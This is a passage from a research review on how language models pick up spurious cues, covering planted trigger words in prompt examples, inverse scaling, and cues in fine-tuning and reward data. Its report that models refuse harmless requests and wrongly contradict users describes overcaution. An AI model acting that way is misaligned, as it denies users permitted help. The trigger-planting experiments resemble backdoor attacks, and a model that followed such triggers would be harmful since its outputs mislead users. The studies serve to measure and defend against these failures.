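| The acting is dreadful. Water | (the model answers) |

The last review is negative, but a model that has linked "water" with positive reviews will label it positive. Negative reviews with the trigger are a minority group, and the prompt contains no examples of them.

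The researchers used two datasets of film reviews (SST2 and MR), one of product reviews (CR) and one of social media posts labeled offensive or not (OLID). Each prompt had four examples, and each result is an average over the ten prompts that did best on validation data. They tested two sizes of the language model GPT-2 (2019) and four sizes of OPT (2022). One trigger was a single word and the other was the sentence "This is a shortcut."

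The table gives the falls in percentage points for the OPT models. The last two columns are averages over the four datasets.

| Model | Word trigger, SST2 | Sentence trigger, CR | Word trigger, average | Sentence trigger, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 5.75 | 49.76 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.82 | 58.56 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 8.51 | 49.19 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 20.63 | 34.58 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

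Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use the trigger. Their SST2 results support this, although the second-smallest model's accuracy hardly fell. On CR with the sentence trigger, the largest model's accuracy fell least. On average, the word trigger reduced OPT-13B's accuracy about twice as much as any smaller model's, while the sentence trigger reduced accuracy about equally at all four sizes. The evidence for a trend with size therefore comes mostly from one model and one kind of trigger.

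The main experiments used four examples per prompt, which may also have favoured this conclusion. When the researchers varied the number from two to eight, using the sentence trigger, performance fell most with two examples for the three smaller OPT models and with four for OPT-13B.

Two checks suggest that the link between trigger and label causes the falls in accuracy. Adding the trigger only to the test items changed accuracy by less than 4 points, and adding it only to the prompt changed it by up to 6.4 points (up to 4.9 for the OPT models). Differences of a few points between model sizes could therefore have other causes.

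### What the fall in accuracy measures

A model that does well on clean reviews has more correct answers to lose. Suppose a model follows the trigger on a share *q* of the triggered items, which always makes it wrong, and otherwise gets the same share right as it does on clean items, *A*. Its accuracy on triggered items is then (1 − *q*)*A*, and the fall is

$$A - (1-q)A = qA, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{\text{fall}}{A}$$

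On OLID with the sentence trigger, the fall in accuracy grew from 29.23 points for OPT-1.3B to 32.18 for OPT-13B. Clean accuracy also grew, from 73.15% to 80.13%, so *q*, the fall divided by clean accuracy, is 40% for both models, and the larger model followed the trigger no more often. Correcting for clean accuracy makes little difference on SST2 with the word trigger, where *q* still rises from about 6% to 21%. On CR with the sentence trigger, *q* falls from 55% to 37%.

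GPT-2 shows the largest gap between model sizes, but it is the least useful comparison. With the word trigger, accuracy fell by an average of 33.71 points over three datasets for the large version and 1.04 for the small one. But the small version was guessing, since it scored only 50% to 53% on clean reviews. Its accuracy barely fell because it kept guessing, so the result doesn't show whether it would resist a cue it had picked up. With the sentence trigger on CR, the small version's accuracy dropped from 52.38% to 9.86%, so even a model that cannot judge reviews can follow a conspicuous enough trigger.

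Tang and colleagues also report the same trend in information extraction, where the model copies text from its input. In one task, they put a sign such as "##" on both sides of the director's name in every example, then put it around an actor's name in the test question. But the largest OPT model's score fell less than the smallest's in all four comparisons, including one where the drops were 6.60 and 15.60 points. The larger GPT-2 model's score did fall more than the smaller one's in three of the four.

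### Ten bets that fit two rules

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. Eleven of the 99 submissions won a prize. In two of the winning tasks, the prompt contains correctly solved examples that happen to suggest a wrong rule.

One of these is Hindsight Neglect. Each example describes a bet and its outcome and asks whether taking the bet was the right decision. The correct answer depends on the *expected value*, the average result if the person could take the same bet many times. In all ten solved examples, people who took good bets won and people who took bad bets lost, so "was it a good bet?" and "did the person win?" give the same answers. In the final question they differ. In one case, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5, so the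 expected value in dollars is

$$0.94 \times (-50) + 0.06 \times 5 = -46.7$$

David happens to win the 5 dollars. The right answer is that he should not have taken the bet, but judging by the outcome gives the opposite answer. All 315 test questions are like this, so the task measures accuracy only on the minority groups. A model that guesses scores about 50%, and one that always judges by the outcome scores 0%.

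Nearly every model series in the contest started near 50% accuracy, then fell below 50% at around 10²² training operations. The smallest models could neither do the task nor pick up the misleading rule. Somewhat larger ones picked up the rule and followed it.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the same eleven tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. The table shows the results on Hindsight Neglect.

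| PaLM size | Standard prompt | Plus one solved test question | Plus one solved question with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 46.7% | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| 8 billion | 20.0% | 21.3% | 56.5% |
| 62 billion | 44.8% | 62.5% | 90.8% |
| 540 billion | 88.3% | 84.1% | 97.1% |

With the standard prompt, accuracy drops and then recovers as models get larger, a pattern called *U-shaped scaling*. With 315 questions, the standard error is at most 2.8 points, so both the drop and the recovery are far too large to be noise. Similarly, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again for GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% for GPT-4, although McKenzie and colleagues are unsure whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series.

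The drop between the two smallest PaLM models may reflect training data as well as size, because the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens (pieces of text) and the others on 780 billion. The recovery from 8 to 540 billion parameters doesn't have this problem.

In the third column, the prompt begins with another complete set of bets, followed by a test question and its correct answer. That question is an exception to the misleading rule, like a waterbird on land in a training set. The 8-billion model gained almost nothing from it, while the 62-billion model gained nearly 18 points. The 540-billion model's small decline is within the noise. Tu and co-authors found that pretrained models benefit similarly from exceptions in their training data.

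The last column shows results when the prompt includes a solved question with step-by-step reasoning, which is known as *chain-of-thought* prompting. When Wei and colleagues kept the solved question but removed the reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 14.0%, so the reasoning added 42.5 points at that size.

Wei and colleagues offer an explanation that they call speculative. Each task contains a true task and an easier distractor task, such as judging a bet by its outcome. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can do the true task and ignore the distractor. This fits Hindsight Neglect well, but they did not measure how well each model did the distractor task alone.

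### How general is the U-shape?

The other task with misleading examples is Repetitive Algebra, where the results depend on who built the model. The prompt has nine solved equations with the answer 39, then one with the answer 35. The model must then solve an equation whose answer is also 39. It will be wrong if it copies the last answer, but it can be right without doing any algebra if it copies the most common one. Accuracy rose with each increase in size in PaLM (22.0%, 39.9%, 44.6%, 90.6%), but fell with size in the Anthropic models, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher. Larger PaLM models may be better at arithmetic, copy the last answer less often or copy the most common answer more often.

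On the nine other prize tasks, the difficulty has other sources. In several, the prompt conflicts with something the model learned in training. Redefine, for example, tells the model to treat π as 462 and asks for its first digit. PaLM's accuracy fell from 71.5% at the smallest size to 44.1% at the largest, because the larger models stuck more closely to the usual meaning instead of following the prompt. Hindsight Neglect therefore doesn't show that models simply follow their prompts more as they grow.

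Wei and colleagues count six of the eleven tasks as U-shaped for PaLM, meaning only that accuracy fell and then rose again at some point as the model grew. They count four as still getting worse with size and one as improving throughout. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM still did worse than a small one on three of the six U-shaped tasks. Accuracy followed the opposite pattern on a task that tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its input, first improving with size and then getting worse.

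Adding more examples to the prompt improved the trend across model sizes on most of the tasks. On Hindsight Neglect, it raised the accuracy of Anthropic's models at every size, but the larger models still did worse than the smaller ones.

### Cues that the prompt does not contain

A model can also learn to rely on a cue during training. In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) call shortcuts learned this way *instinctive* and those that come from the prompt's examples *acquired*. They add that instinctive shortcuts may make acquired ones easier to pick up.

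*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) mainly tests instinctive shortcuts, on the same kind of task as MultiNLI. In its hardest set, the second sentence of each pair is a complete clause from the first. For example, "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" does not imply "The student waited", but the overlap makes it look as though it does. The table shows the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA2-Chat models (2023) on pairs like this one, where the overlap is misleading.

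| Prompt | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 25.4% | 0.8% | 34.9% |
| Three examples | 33.1% | 12.1% | 1.6% |
| No examples, step-by-step reasoning | 34.1% | 41.7% | 25.3% |
| Three examples with reasoning | 42.1% | 32.6% | 38.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, larger models are more likely to use shortcuts both with and without examples. The results in the second row fit this claim, as do the three-example results on the two other kinds of overlap tested. The results in the first row do not, because the largest model did best and the middle one failed almost completely. With reasoning, there was no consistent trend with model size.

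With three examples, the 70-billion model classified 99.6% of the pairs correctly when the clause did follow and 1.6% when it didn't, so it answered "entailment" to nearly everything in this set. On a balanced set of ordinary sentence pairs, where always answering "entailment" would score 33.3%, it scored 57.8%, so the overlap probably caused its errors on the first set. ChatGLM3, a smaller model, scored 100% and 0% on the same two kinds of pair but only 35.6% on ordinary pairs. It probably gave one answer regardless of the input, so its 0% is not good evidence that it relied on overlap.

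The three examples were drawn at random from MultiNLI and had no planted cue, but they still greatly reduced some models' accuracy. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the misleading clause pairs fell from 40.2% to 9.3%, but was 35.0% when the examples came from the overlap datasets instead. On another kind of overlap, where the second sentence rearranges words from the first, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 38.7% with the MultiNLI examples and was 90.3% with the overlap examples. The ordinary examples seem to have strengthened the model's tendency to treat overlap as entailment, and examples closer to the test mostly reversed this.

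Results for Meta's LLaMA3 models, from 2024, were mixed. Without examples, accuracy on the misleading clause pairs fell from 40.1% at 8 billion parameters to 11.1% at 70 billion, but accuracy on the rearranged words rose from 89.2% to 96.8%. With reasoning, the larger model scored slightly higher on the clause pairs, at 71.6% against 68.6%.

Accuracy often differed more between developers than between model sizes. Without examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model got 75.9% of the misleading clause pairs right, more than twice the score of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2-Chat. GPT-4, which does best on most of the tests, got 80.0%.

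### Picking up a pattern and relying on it

A larger model might follow a trigger more often because it is better at picking up any pattern in its prompt, including useful ones. The share *q* from the trigger test combines two quantities. Let *n* be how often the model picks up the link between trigger and label, and *f* how often it follows that link once it has picked it up:

$$q = n \times f$$

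If *n* rises from 20% to 80% as a model grows while *f* drops from 90% to 40%, *q* rises from 18% to 32%. The larger model would be less inclined to trust the cue, but the cue would cause it to make more mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that *n* grows with model size. Song and colleagues' survey cites a finding by Pan and colleagues that only larger models can use additional examples to learn a new link between inputs and labels. The survey concludes that larger models are more prone to both kinds of shortcut, but the mixed results from Tang, Yuan and their colleagues don't justify so strong a claim. Better use of examples would still explain why the word trigger affected OPT-13B most.

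The trigger test cannot separate *n* from *f* because the trigger is misleading in every test. Researchers would also need to run the same prompts with the trigger as the intended rule. If a model could not use the trigger then, its *n* would be low, and researchers could infer little about *f* from its resistance in the original test.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, ran something close to this, although not across sizes. Their prompts had 16 examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, such as whether a review was positive and whether it was about a film or a restaurant. They tested the model on 1,200 items where the two features disagreed. If *h* is one of the features, the model's *h-accuracy* is the share of those items on which its answer matches *h*:

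$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to item *x*. The two accuracies add up to 100%, so 50% means the model favors neither feature. Neither answer is wrong, since the prompt doesn't say which feature the user has in mind.

In January 2023, the researchers compared the original GPT-3 with text-davinci-002, a version further trained to follow instructions. Both models generally preferred sentiment to features such as a review's length or final punctuation mark. On pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to prefer shallow features such as word overlap, while the instruction-trained version preferred the intended feature. Neither had a clear preference on CivilComments.

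Without a hint, the instruction-trained model used the alternative feature on 30.5% of items, averaged over tasks. Instructing it to use that feature raised this to 54.7%, and adding explanations to the examples raised it to 64.3%. The model could therefore use the feature much more than it did by default, so its low default use was partly a preference. The instruction had almost no effect on the original GPT-3, which used the feature on 46.9% of items without it and 44.5% with it. The two versions differ in pretraining data as well as instruction training, so either could explain the difference in preference.

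Hindsight Neglect is the best evidence that the two quantities can diverge as a model grows. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM must have picked up the outcome-based rule, since guessing would not produce a score of 20.0%. The 540-billion-parameter model could probably pick up the same rule, yet it followed it at most 12% of the time. For PaLM on this task, *f* seems to have fallen as the model grew.

Step-by-step reasoning can also reduce *f* without changing the model. PaLM 62B and LLaMA2-Chat 13B made far fewer mistakes with reasoning than without it. None of these studies tested a model trained to reason at length before answering, and their newest models date from 2024. The results with chain-of-thought prompts suggest that such training would help, but the reasoning itself can also follow the misleading cue. Yuan and colleagues give examples in which a model reasons step by step that one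 sentence follows from another because the words match.

### Training a model to distrust cues in its examples

Language models acquire in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text, and this training doesn't specifically reward them for spotting unreliable cues. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) tested whether direct training could teach a model to spot them. They trained a transformer with 80 million parameters on sequences of labelled Waterbirds pictures, in which 10% of each kind of bird had an unusual background. A frozen image network converted each picture into 768 numbers, which the transformer took as input.

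The standard method trains the model to predict each label from the pictures and labels before it. Trained this way, the model unexpectedly memorised how to tell the birds apart and ignored the examples, so it did no better on its worst group with 512 examples than with 2. The researchers then shuffled the order of the 768 numbers differently for each sequence, which forced the model to learn the task in context, from the examples. Its accuracy was still about 5 points lower on the worst group than on the majority groups.

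Their own method also changes what the model has to predict. After each labelled example, the model classifies an extra bird from a set in which all four groups are equally common. Using the background therefore no longer helps, even though the labelled examples are skewed. On Waterbirds, the model beat both ERM and group DRO at almost every number of examples.

The trained model had apparently learned to ignore one particular background cue, not misleading cues in general. A harder version of Waterbirds added a strong background signal to the 768 numbers that represent each picture. On it, the model got 100% of the majority groups right and 0% of the minority groups. Its worst-group accuracy was 9.3% when it had to name the background instead of the bird.

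Training on many artificial tasks worked better. Harutyunyan and colleagues took pairs of animal and plant species and, for a minority of the pictures, replaced some of the 768 numbers representing each picture with those from the other species. The new model handled species it had not trained on and also beat ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds. It coped with an added background signal until the signal was about 40% as strong as the picture's own numbers, and failed completely when the two were equally strong. The researchers experimented with only one model size and note that larger models might behave differently.

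## Do the largest models still learn misleading cues from their training data?

The largest models still learn misleading cues from their training data. Researchers have found signs of such cues in commercial models from late 2025, and have traced some cues to the training data of an open model with versions of up to 405 billion parameters. There is much less evidence that size matters. Studies of cues learned in training, as opposed to cues in a prompt, mostly show a flat or irregular trend with size. Changing the training data had a much larger effect.

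Few of these studies report worst-group accuracy. Large language models answer open-ended questions, so there is often no fixed list of labels and attributes to form groups from. Researchers instead compare a model's answers with and without the cue, or with the cue reversed. This comparison shows whether the model uses the cue, but it averages over cases that worst-group accuracy would measure separately.

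### Cues planted in fine-tuning data

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted cues in three text datasets. In one version of the Yelp reviews, they added the word "honestly" to every five-star review, 75% of four-star reviews and so on down to none of the one-star reviews. Other cues were subtler. They had a language model rewrite reviews in a formal or casual style, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, and matched the style to the rating. In a set of beer reviews, the task was to rate how the beer felt in the mouth, and the cue was a comment on its aroma whose rating matched.

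They fine-tuned BERT, with 110 million parameters, and three of Meta's Llama models, then tested each on data with the same pattern and on data with the pattern reversed. They scored the models by macro F1, which measures how reliably a model identifies each class and averages the results across classes. The table shows how many points the score fell when the cue was reversed. A model that ignored the cue would show a drop of about zero.

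| Dataset and cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, "honestly" | 31.0 | 4.2 | 9.9 | 56.2 |
| Yelp, formal or casual style | 21.5 | 3.0 | 25.1 | 10.0 |
| Yelp, author's style | 33.4 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 |
| Emotions, "honestly" | 48.1 | 32.0 | 22.9 | 11.0 |
| Emotions, author's style | 45.1 | 31.3 | 36.7 | 34.0 |
| Beer, rating of the aroma | 21.1 | 2.5 | 22.6 | 8.9 |

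The fall was larger for Llama 2 13B than for 7B in eight of the twelve combinations of dataset and cue, smaller in three and practically equal in one. Doubling the size therefore seems to have made the model rely slightly more on the cues, but there are reasons to doubt this. The 56-point fall is not statistically significant, so the runs behind it must have varied widely. With the formal and casual styles on Yelp, the 13B model also scored 13 points lower than the 7B model on the test set where the cue still worked. Greater reliance on the cue would have raised that score, so the larger model probably trained badly. Zhou and colleagues list one learning rate per dataset for all the Llama models, which may not have suited the 13B model.

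The macro F1 score is also unreliable. On the Yelp test set with "honestly", Llama 2 7B had an accuracy of 71.9% but a macro F1 of only 51.4. The two should be close because every rating is equally common, and they were close for BERT. A likely cause is that the Llama model sometimes gave answers outside the five-point scale. Each such answer would count as an extra class with a score of zero, and averaging five classes at 72 with two at zero gives 51. A few such answers could therefore change a model's score by more than most of the differences between 7B and 13B.

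Llama 3 8B is nearly the same size as Llama 2 7B, but Meta trained it on more and better data. It relied on the cue less in five cases and more in seven, by as much as 22 points. So changing the training data and architecture while keeping the size nearly constant had effects about as large and inconsistent as doubling the size.

The reversed test set is easier than a worst group would be. The Yelp data has ten groups, one for each rating with and without "honestly", and two of them have no training examples (one-star reviews with the word and five-star reviews without it). The reversed test set includes those two groups, but a fifth of it is three-star reviews, which contain the word as often as before. Reversal reduced accuracy less when the cue was less reliable. On the emotions data, the 7B model's accuracy fell by 48.9 points under reversal when the word appeared in every text labelled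 as excited, by 34.9 when it appeared in 80% of them, and by 11.3 at 60%.

### Grammar as a cue to subject matter

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) used sentence structure as a cue. They took pairs of related names, such as Paris and France, from a database built on Wikipedia and grouped the facts by subject. They gave each subject its own grammatical pattern, a fixed order of parts of speech. A fact about a country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The wording doesn't mention countries, so only the pattern connects the sentence to its subject.

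They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 such sentences. They then asked the models to complete facts in the subject's own pattern, in a pattern borrowed from another subject, and in reworded versions of both.

| OLMo 2 Instruct | Own pattern | Borrowed pattern | Own pattern, reworded | Borrowed pattern, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93% | 42% | 53% | 44% |
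| 7B | 92% | 51% | 75% | 63% |
| 13B | 94% | 40% | 84% | 50% |

Accuracy fell by 51, 41 and 54 points when a subject's own pattern was replaced with one borrowed from another subject, with no trend across model sizes. The larger models handled rewording better within a subject, but the 13B model lost 34 points when the reworded pattern came from another subject, compared with 9 for the 1B model. Part of that difference is because the 1B model started from a lower accuracy. The 13B model was still slightly more accurate than the 1B model on reworded, borrowed patterns, so the largest model did not do worst.

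Replacing words with their opposites had little effect. All three models still completed at least 90% of the facts when the sentence kept its usual pattern but no longer made sense. They seem to have relied more on the pattern and the name than on the sentence's meaning.

The borrowed patterns correspond to minority groups with no training examples, as if every waterbird in the training set had been on water. The test averages accuracy over these groups, which could hide a subject where the model fails almost completely.

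Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained, including GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. On a sentiment task with words replaced by synonyms, accuracy was lower on "cross-domain" patterns than on "in-domain" ones, by 33 points for GPT-4o and 56 for GPT-4o-mini. But here they defined a pattern as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with it, and cross-domain if it had not. Patterns that are harder for any reason therefore end up in the cross-domain group, so some of the gap results from the definition. GPT-4o-mini's four in-domain scores on this task are also all multiples of one eighth, which suggests very few test items. The researchers call the GPT-4o results speculative because they can't confirm what data OpenAI trained it on.

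### Cues that developers leave in by accident

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies misleading cues that nobody planted in the training data. Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant through *post-training*, which usually combines supervised training on example conversations with reinforcement learning. They assemble the examples from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and each dataset has its own quirks. If the prompts in a coding dataset are unusually formal, a model may learn to answer formal prompts with code.

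To search for such behaviour, the researchers had a language model write prompts that combined randomly chosen features, such as a topic or a style of phrasing. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how out of place a given behaviour was. Over up to 20 rounds, the search then favoured features from prompts whose replies had scored high. The table gives the share of each model's 75 final results that were clear failures.

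| Misplaced behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Analysis that ignores the user's distress | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
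| Unneeded code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Unneeded mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |

The search looks for the worst cases, so a score of 100% means that it reliably found prompts that trigger the behaviour, not that the model fails at that rate in ordinary use. The failures were repeatable, though. When the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled each version 100 times, the failure rate was typically tens of per cent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" all 20 times, but never answered "no" to "Can 2+5=7?".

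The three Claude models show no clear trend. Opus, which Anthropic sells as its most capable tier, had far fewer refusals and contradictions than the others but the most unnecessary code. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models, and they may also differ in post-training.

The training data of the commercial models is private, so the link between their failures and a cue in that data can only be inferred. Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, can be checked directly because its developers released the data. About 250 of its roughly 940,000 supervised examples reject a false claim about an invention, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?". The model learned to reject true claims in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues retrained it with fewer of these examples, or added examples that accept true claims,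 it rejected fewer true claims.

Here, the form of the question is the spurious attribute, and true claims in that form are a minority group missing from the original data. Adding such claims is the same remedy as adding images of waterbirds on land.

#### Tülu 3 at three sizes

Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which share the same supervised data and have very similar post-training overall. For each of three cues, Murray and colleagues took ordinary prompts, added the cue, and measured the change in how often the associated behaviour appeared:

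$$\Delta = P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{prompt with cue}) - P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{original prompt})$$

The first cue was the language of the question, since the model had learned to answer briefly in Malay and Indonesian. The second was the phrase "Write a Python function", which made the model skip any introduction to its code. The third was a backstory about a character in a maths problem, which triggered a particular solution format.

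The 8B model was the most consistently affected, but all three sizes had clearly learned the cues, and the researchers saw no obvious pattern beyond that. The sizes span a factor of about 50, the widest range in any of these comparisons, and the supervised data did not change. This is good evidence that scale doesn't remove such cues, but weaker evidence that the smallest model is the most susceptible. The researchers used the 8B model as their test bed, so they probably chose cues that were strong in it, and such cues would tend to look weaker in any other model.

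Δ also differs from worst-group accuracy because a short answer in Malay can be correct, so a model can have a large Δ without losing accuracy on any group. Other cues did reduce Tülu 3's accuracy. Some of its supervised examples ask for a yes or no answer in a distinctive layout. When the researchers put 1,500 logic questions into that layout, Tülu 3 often gave one-word answers and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model of similar size with different training data, hardly changed.

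Reinforcement learning had an unpredictable effect on the three cues tracked through the later stages of Tülu 3's post-training. They sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker, but generally did not disappear.

### Cues from pretraining

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with a birthplace, university, employer and other attributes, and linked each surname to particular attributes. With probability ρ, a person's attribute matched their surname; otherwise it was chosen at random. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about people in the descriptions and to say "I don't know" about people who weren't.

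As ρ rose, the models recalled fewer facts about people in the training data and were less likely to say they didn't know when asked about invented people who weren't in it. For the invented people, they tended to give whatever answer the surname suggested. Increasing model size from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not reduce the loss of recall or the failure to say they didn't know.

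However, almost all the wrong answers about known people were "I don't know" rather than guesses from the surname. The recall score also isn't a worst-group accuracy, because it averages over people who fit the surname pattern and people who don't. A separate score for known people whose birthplace contradicts their surname would show whether larger models memorise these exceptions better, as the 2020 account of large image networks would predict.

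The researchers also offer a theoretical reason why more data would not help. In their simplified model, a smooth regression method $f_N$ learns from *N* examples with labels of 1 and −1. In one region $\mathcal{C}$ of the input space, the label almost always follows from the position, as a birthplace might follow from a surname. Elsewhere, the labels are random. With high probability,

$$|f_N(x)| \ge 0.98 - U_N \ \text{ for } x \in \mathcal{C}, \qquad |f_N(x)| \le U_N \ \text{ elsewhere}$$

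where $U_N$ shrinks to zero as *N* grows. The size of the output is the model's confidence. In $\mathcal{C}$ it approaches 0.98 for any input, including a person the model has never encountered, so high confidence says nothing about whether the model knows the fact.

Wang and colleagues studied larger models, measuring how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two open models were more confident, and more consistent over ten attempts, when the names often appeared together. Asked which society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, one model chose the Association for Computing Machinery, which appears with the phrase "computer scientist" in far more articles than the correct answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, does. This is a correlation, and the four models differ in too many ways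 to isolate the effect of size.

### Questions about images

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for cues that mislead models when they answer questions about pictures. They started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and kept those where a cue seemed to be the cause, such as an umbrella on a sunny day that made the model answer "rainy". For each question, they generated ten new images with the cue and ten without it, and kept the question only if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in one of three models. They then tested 15 models on the remaining 124 cues.

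| Model | Original images with a cue (124) | Generated images with a cue (1,240) | Ordinary questions (1,240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.8% | 23.4% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |

Random guessing would score 40.7% on the images with a cue. The larger Llama did better than the smaller one on ordinary questions but worse on both the original and generated images with a cue. It trailed by 6 points on the original images, which is only about one standard error. The two Qwen models scored about the same on the generated images. GPT-4o scored twice as high as GPT-4o-mini on the generated images but lower on the originals, as expected, because the originals are questions that GPT-4o had already failed.

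This test comes closer to measuring worst-group accuracy than the others, because every image with a cue belongs to a minority group, where the cue points to the wrong answer. But the score is an average over 124 cues, and the ordinary questions are on other subjects, so they aren't a matching majority group.

Fine-tuning had a far larger effect than size. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on generated images for some of the cues and tested them on cues not in the training set. On the original images, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 80.0% for Llama 3.2 11B and from 35.2% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 17 and 14 points. The models may have partly learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which was always wrong in that training data. This would hurt them on questions where the obvious answer is right.

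### Cues that rewards reinforce

Many language models now act as *agents* that can search the web or run code while they work on a problem. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 maths problems, where running code is useful. They added a meaningless tag to all the factual questions and then put the same tag on maths problems.

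| Tag on the factual questions | Extra searches on DeepMath problems | Extra searches on GSM8K problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a web index entry | 19.9 points | 39.2 points |
| Instruction to mark the final answer | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| The word "reference" | 7.7 points | 20.1 points |

Like Δ for Tülu 3, the figures are differences, here the share of problems on which the agent searched with the tag minus the share without it. With the web index tag, the agent searched on 40.1% of GSM8K's school-level word problems, compared with 0.9% without it. Its accuracy barely changed, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without. Worst-group accuracy would therefore have missed most of this behaviour, since an agent can run an unnecessary search, ignore the result and still answer correctly.

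Tags that suggested code, placed on the maths problems, produced almost no extra use of code on the factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to *competence*. The agent's accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on maths stayed flat, and cues attached only to the tool that it had learned to use well. The reward gives a plausible reason. For a question *x*, the chance of a correct answer is

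$$P(R=1 \mid x) = \sum_{T} \pi(T \mid x)\, P(R=1 \mid x, T)$$

where π(*T* | *x*) is the probability that the agent chooses tool *T*. Training raises this sum by making useful tools more likely. Search made a large difference on factual questions, so training pushed its probability up whenever the tag was present. Code apparently added little on maths, so there was little push for a tag to pick up.

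These experiments varied the cue and the reward, not the size of the model, and the competence explanation does not clearly predict the effect of size. A larger agent might learn to use more tools and so pick up more cues, or it might use its tools well from the start, leaving less for training to reinforce. The reward was easy to fix. When the researchers subtracted half a point for every tool call that a separate language model judged unnecessary, the extra searches fell to between 0 and 0.3 points, with no loss of accuracy.

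### What changes when only the size changes?

The comparisons below come closest to isolating the effect of model size, because the models in each row belong to one family and share at least their fine-tuning data.

| Models | Parameters | What stayed the same | Reliance on the cue as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language models (Wang and colleagues) | 0.1 to 1 billion | All training data | No relief |
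| OLMo 2 (Shaib and colleagues) | 1 to 13 billion | Fine-tuning data | No trend, or more when reworded |
| Llama 2 (Zhou and colleagues) | 7 to 13 billion | Fine-tuning data | Usually more, but noisy |
| Tülu 3 (Murray and colleagues) | 8 to 405 billion | Supervised post-training data | No clear pattern, perhaps less |

These results suggest that increasing a model's size does not by itself remove a learned cue or reliably strengthen it. The effects of training data are much better established, because researchers changed a single model's data and found that its reliance on the cue changed. Post-training methods also matter, as the penalty for unnecessary tool calls shows, but their effects are harder to predict.

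Larger pretrained models seem to gain most from exceptions to a cue, and most of these tests had none, so a flat trend might be expected. The grammatical patterns had no exceptions because each subject had its own pattern, and the 250 rejected inventions in Tülu 3 had none either. The flat trends may therefore reflect the data more than what large models can do.

Researchers could run a better test with Tülu 3 by adding 0, 10, 50 or 250 true claims about inventions to its supervised data, training the 8B, 70B and 405B versions on each mixture, and measuring how often each rejects true claims. If the larger versions needed fewer of the added exceptions to learn the right rule, that would show a benefit of size that none of these comparisons could detect.

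## Which of these regimes are frontier models in?

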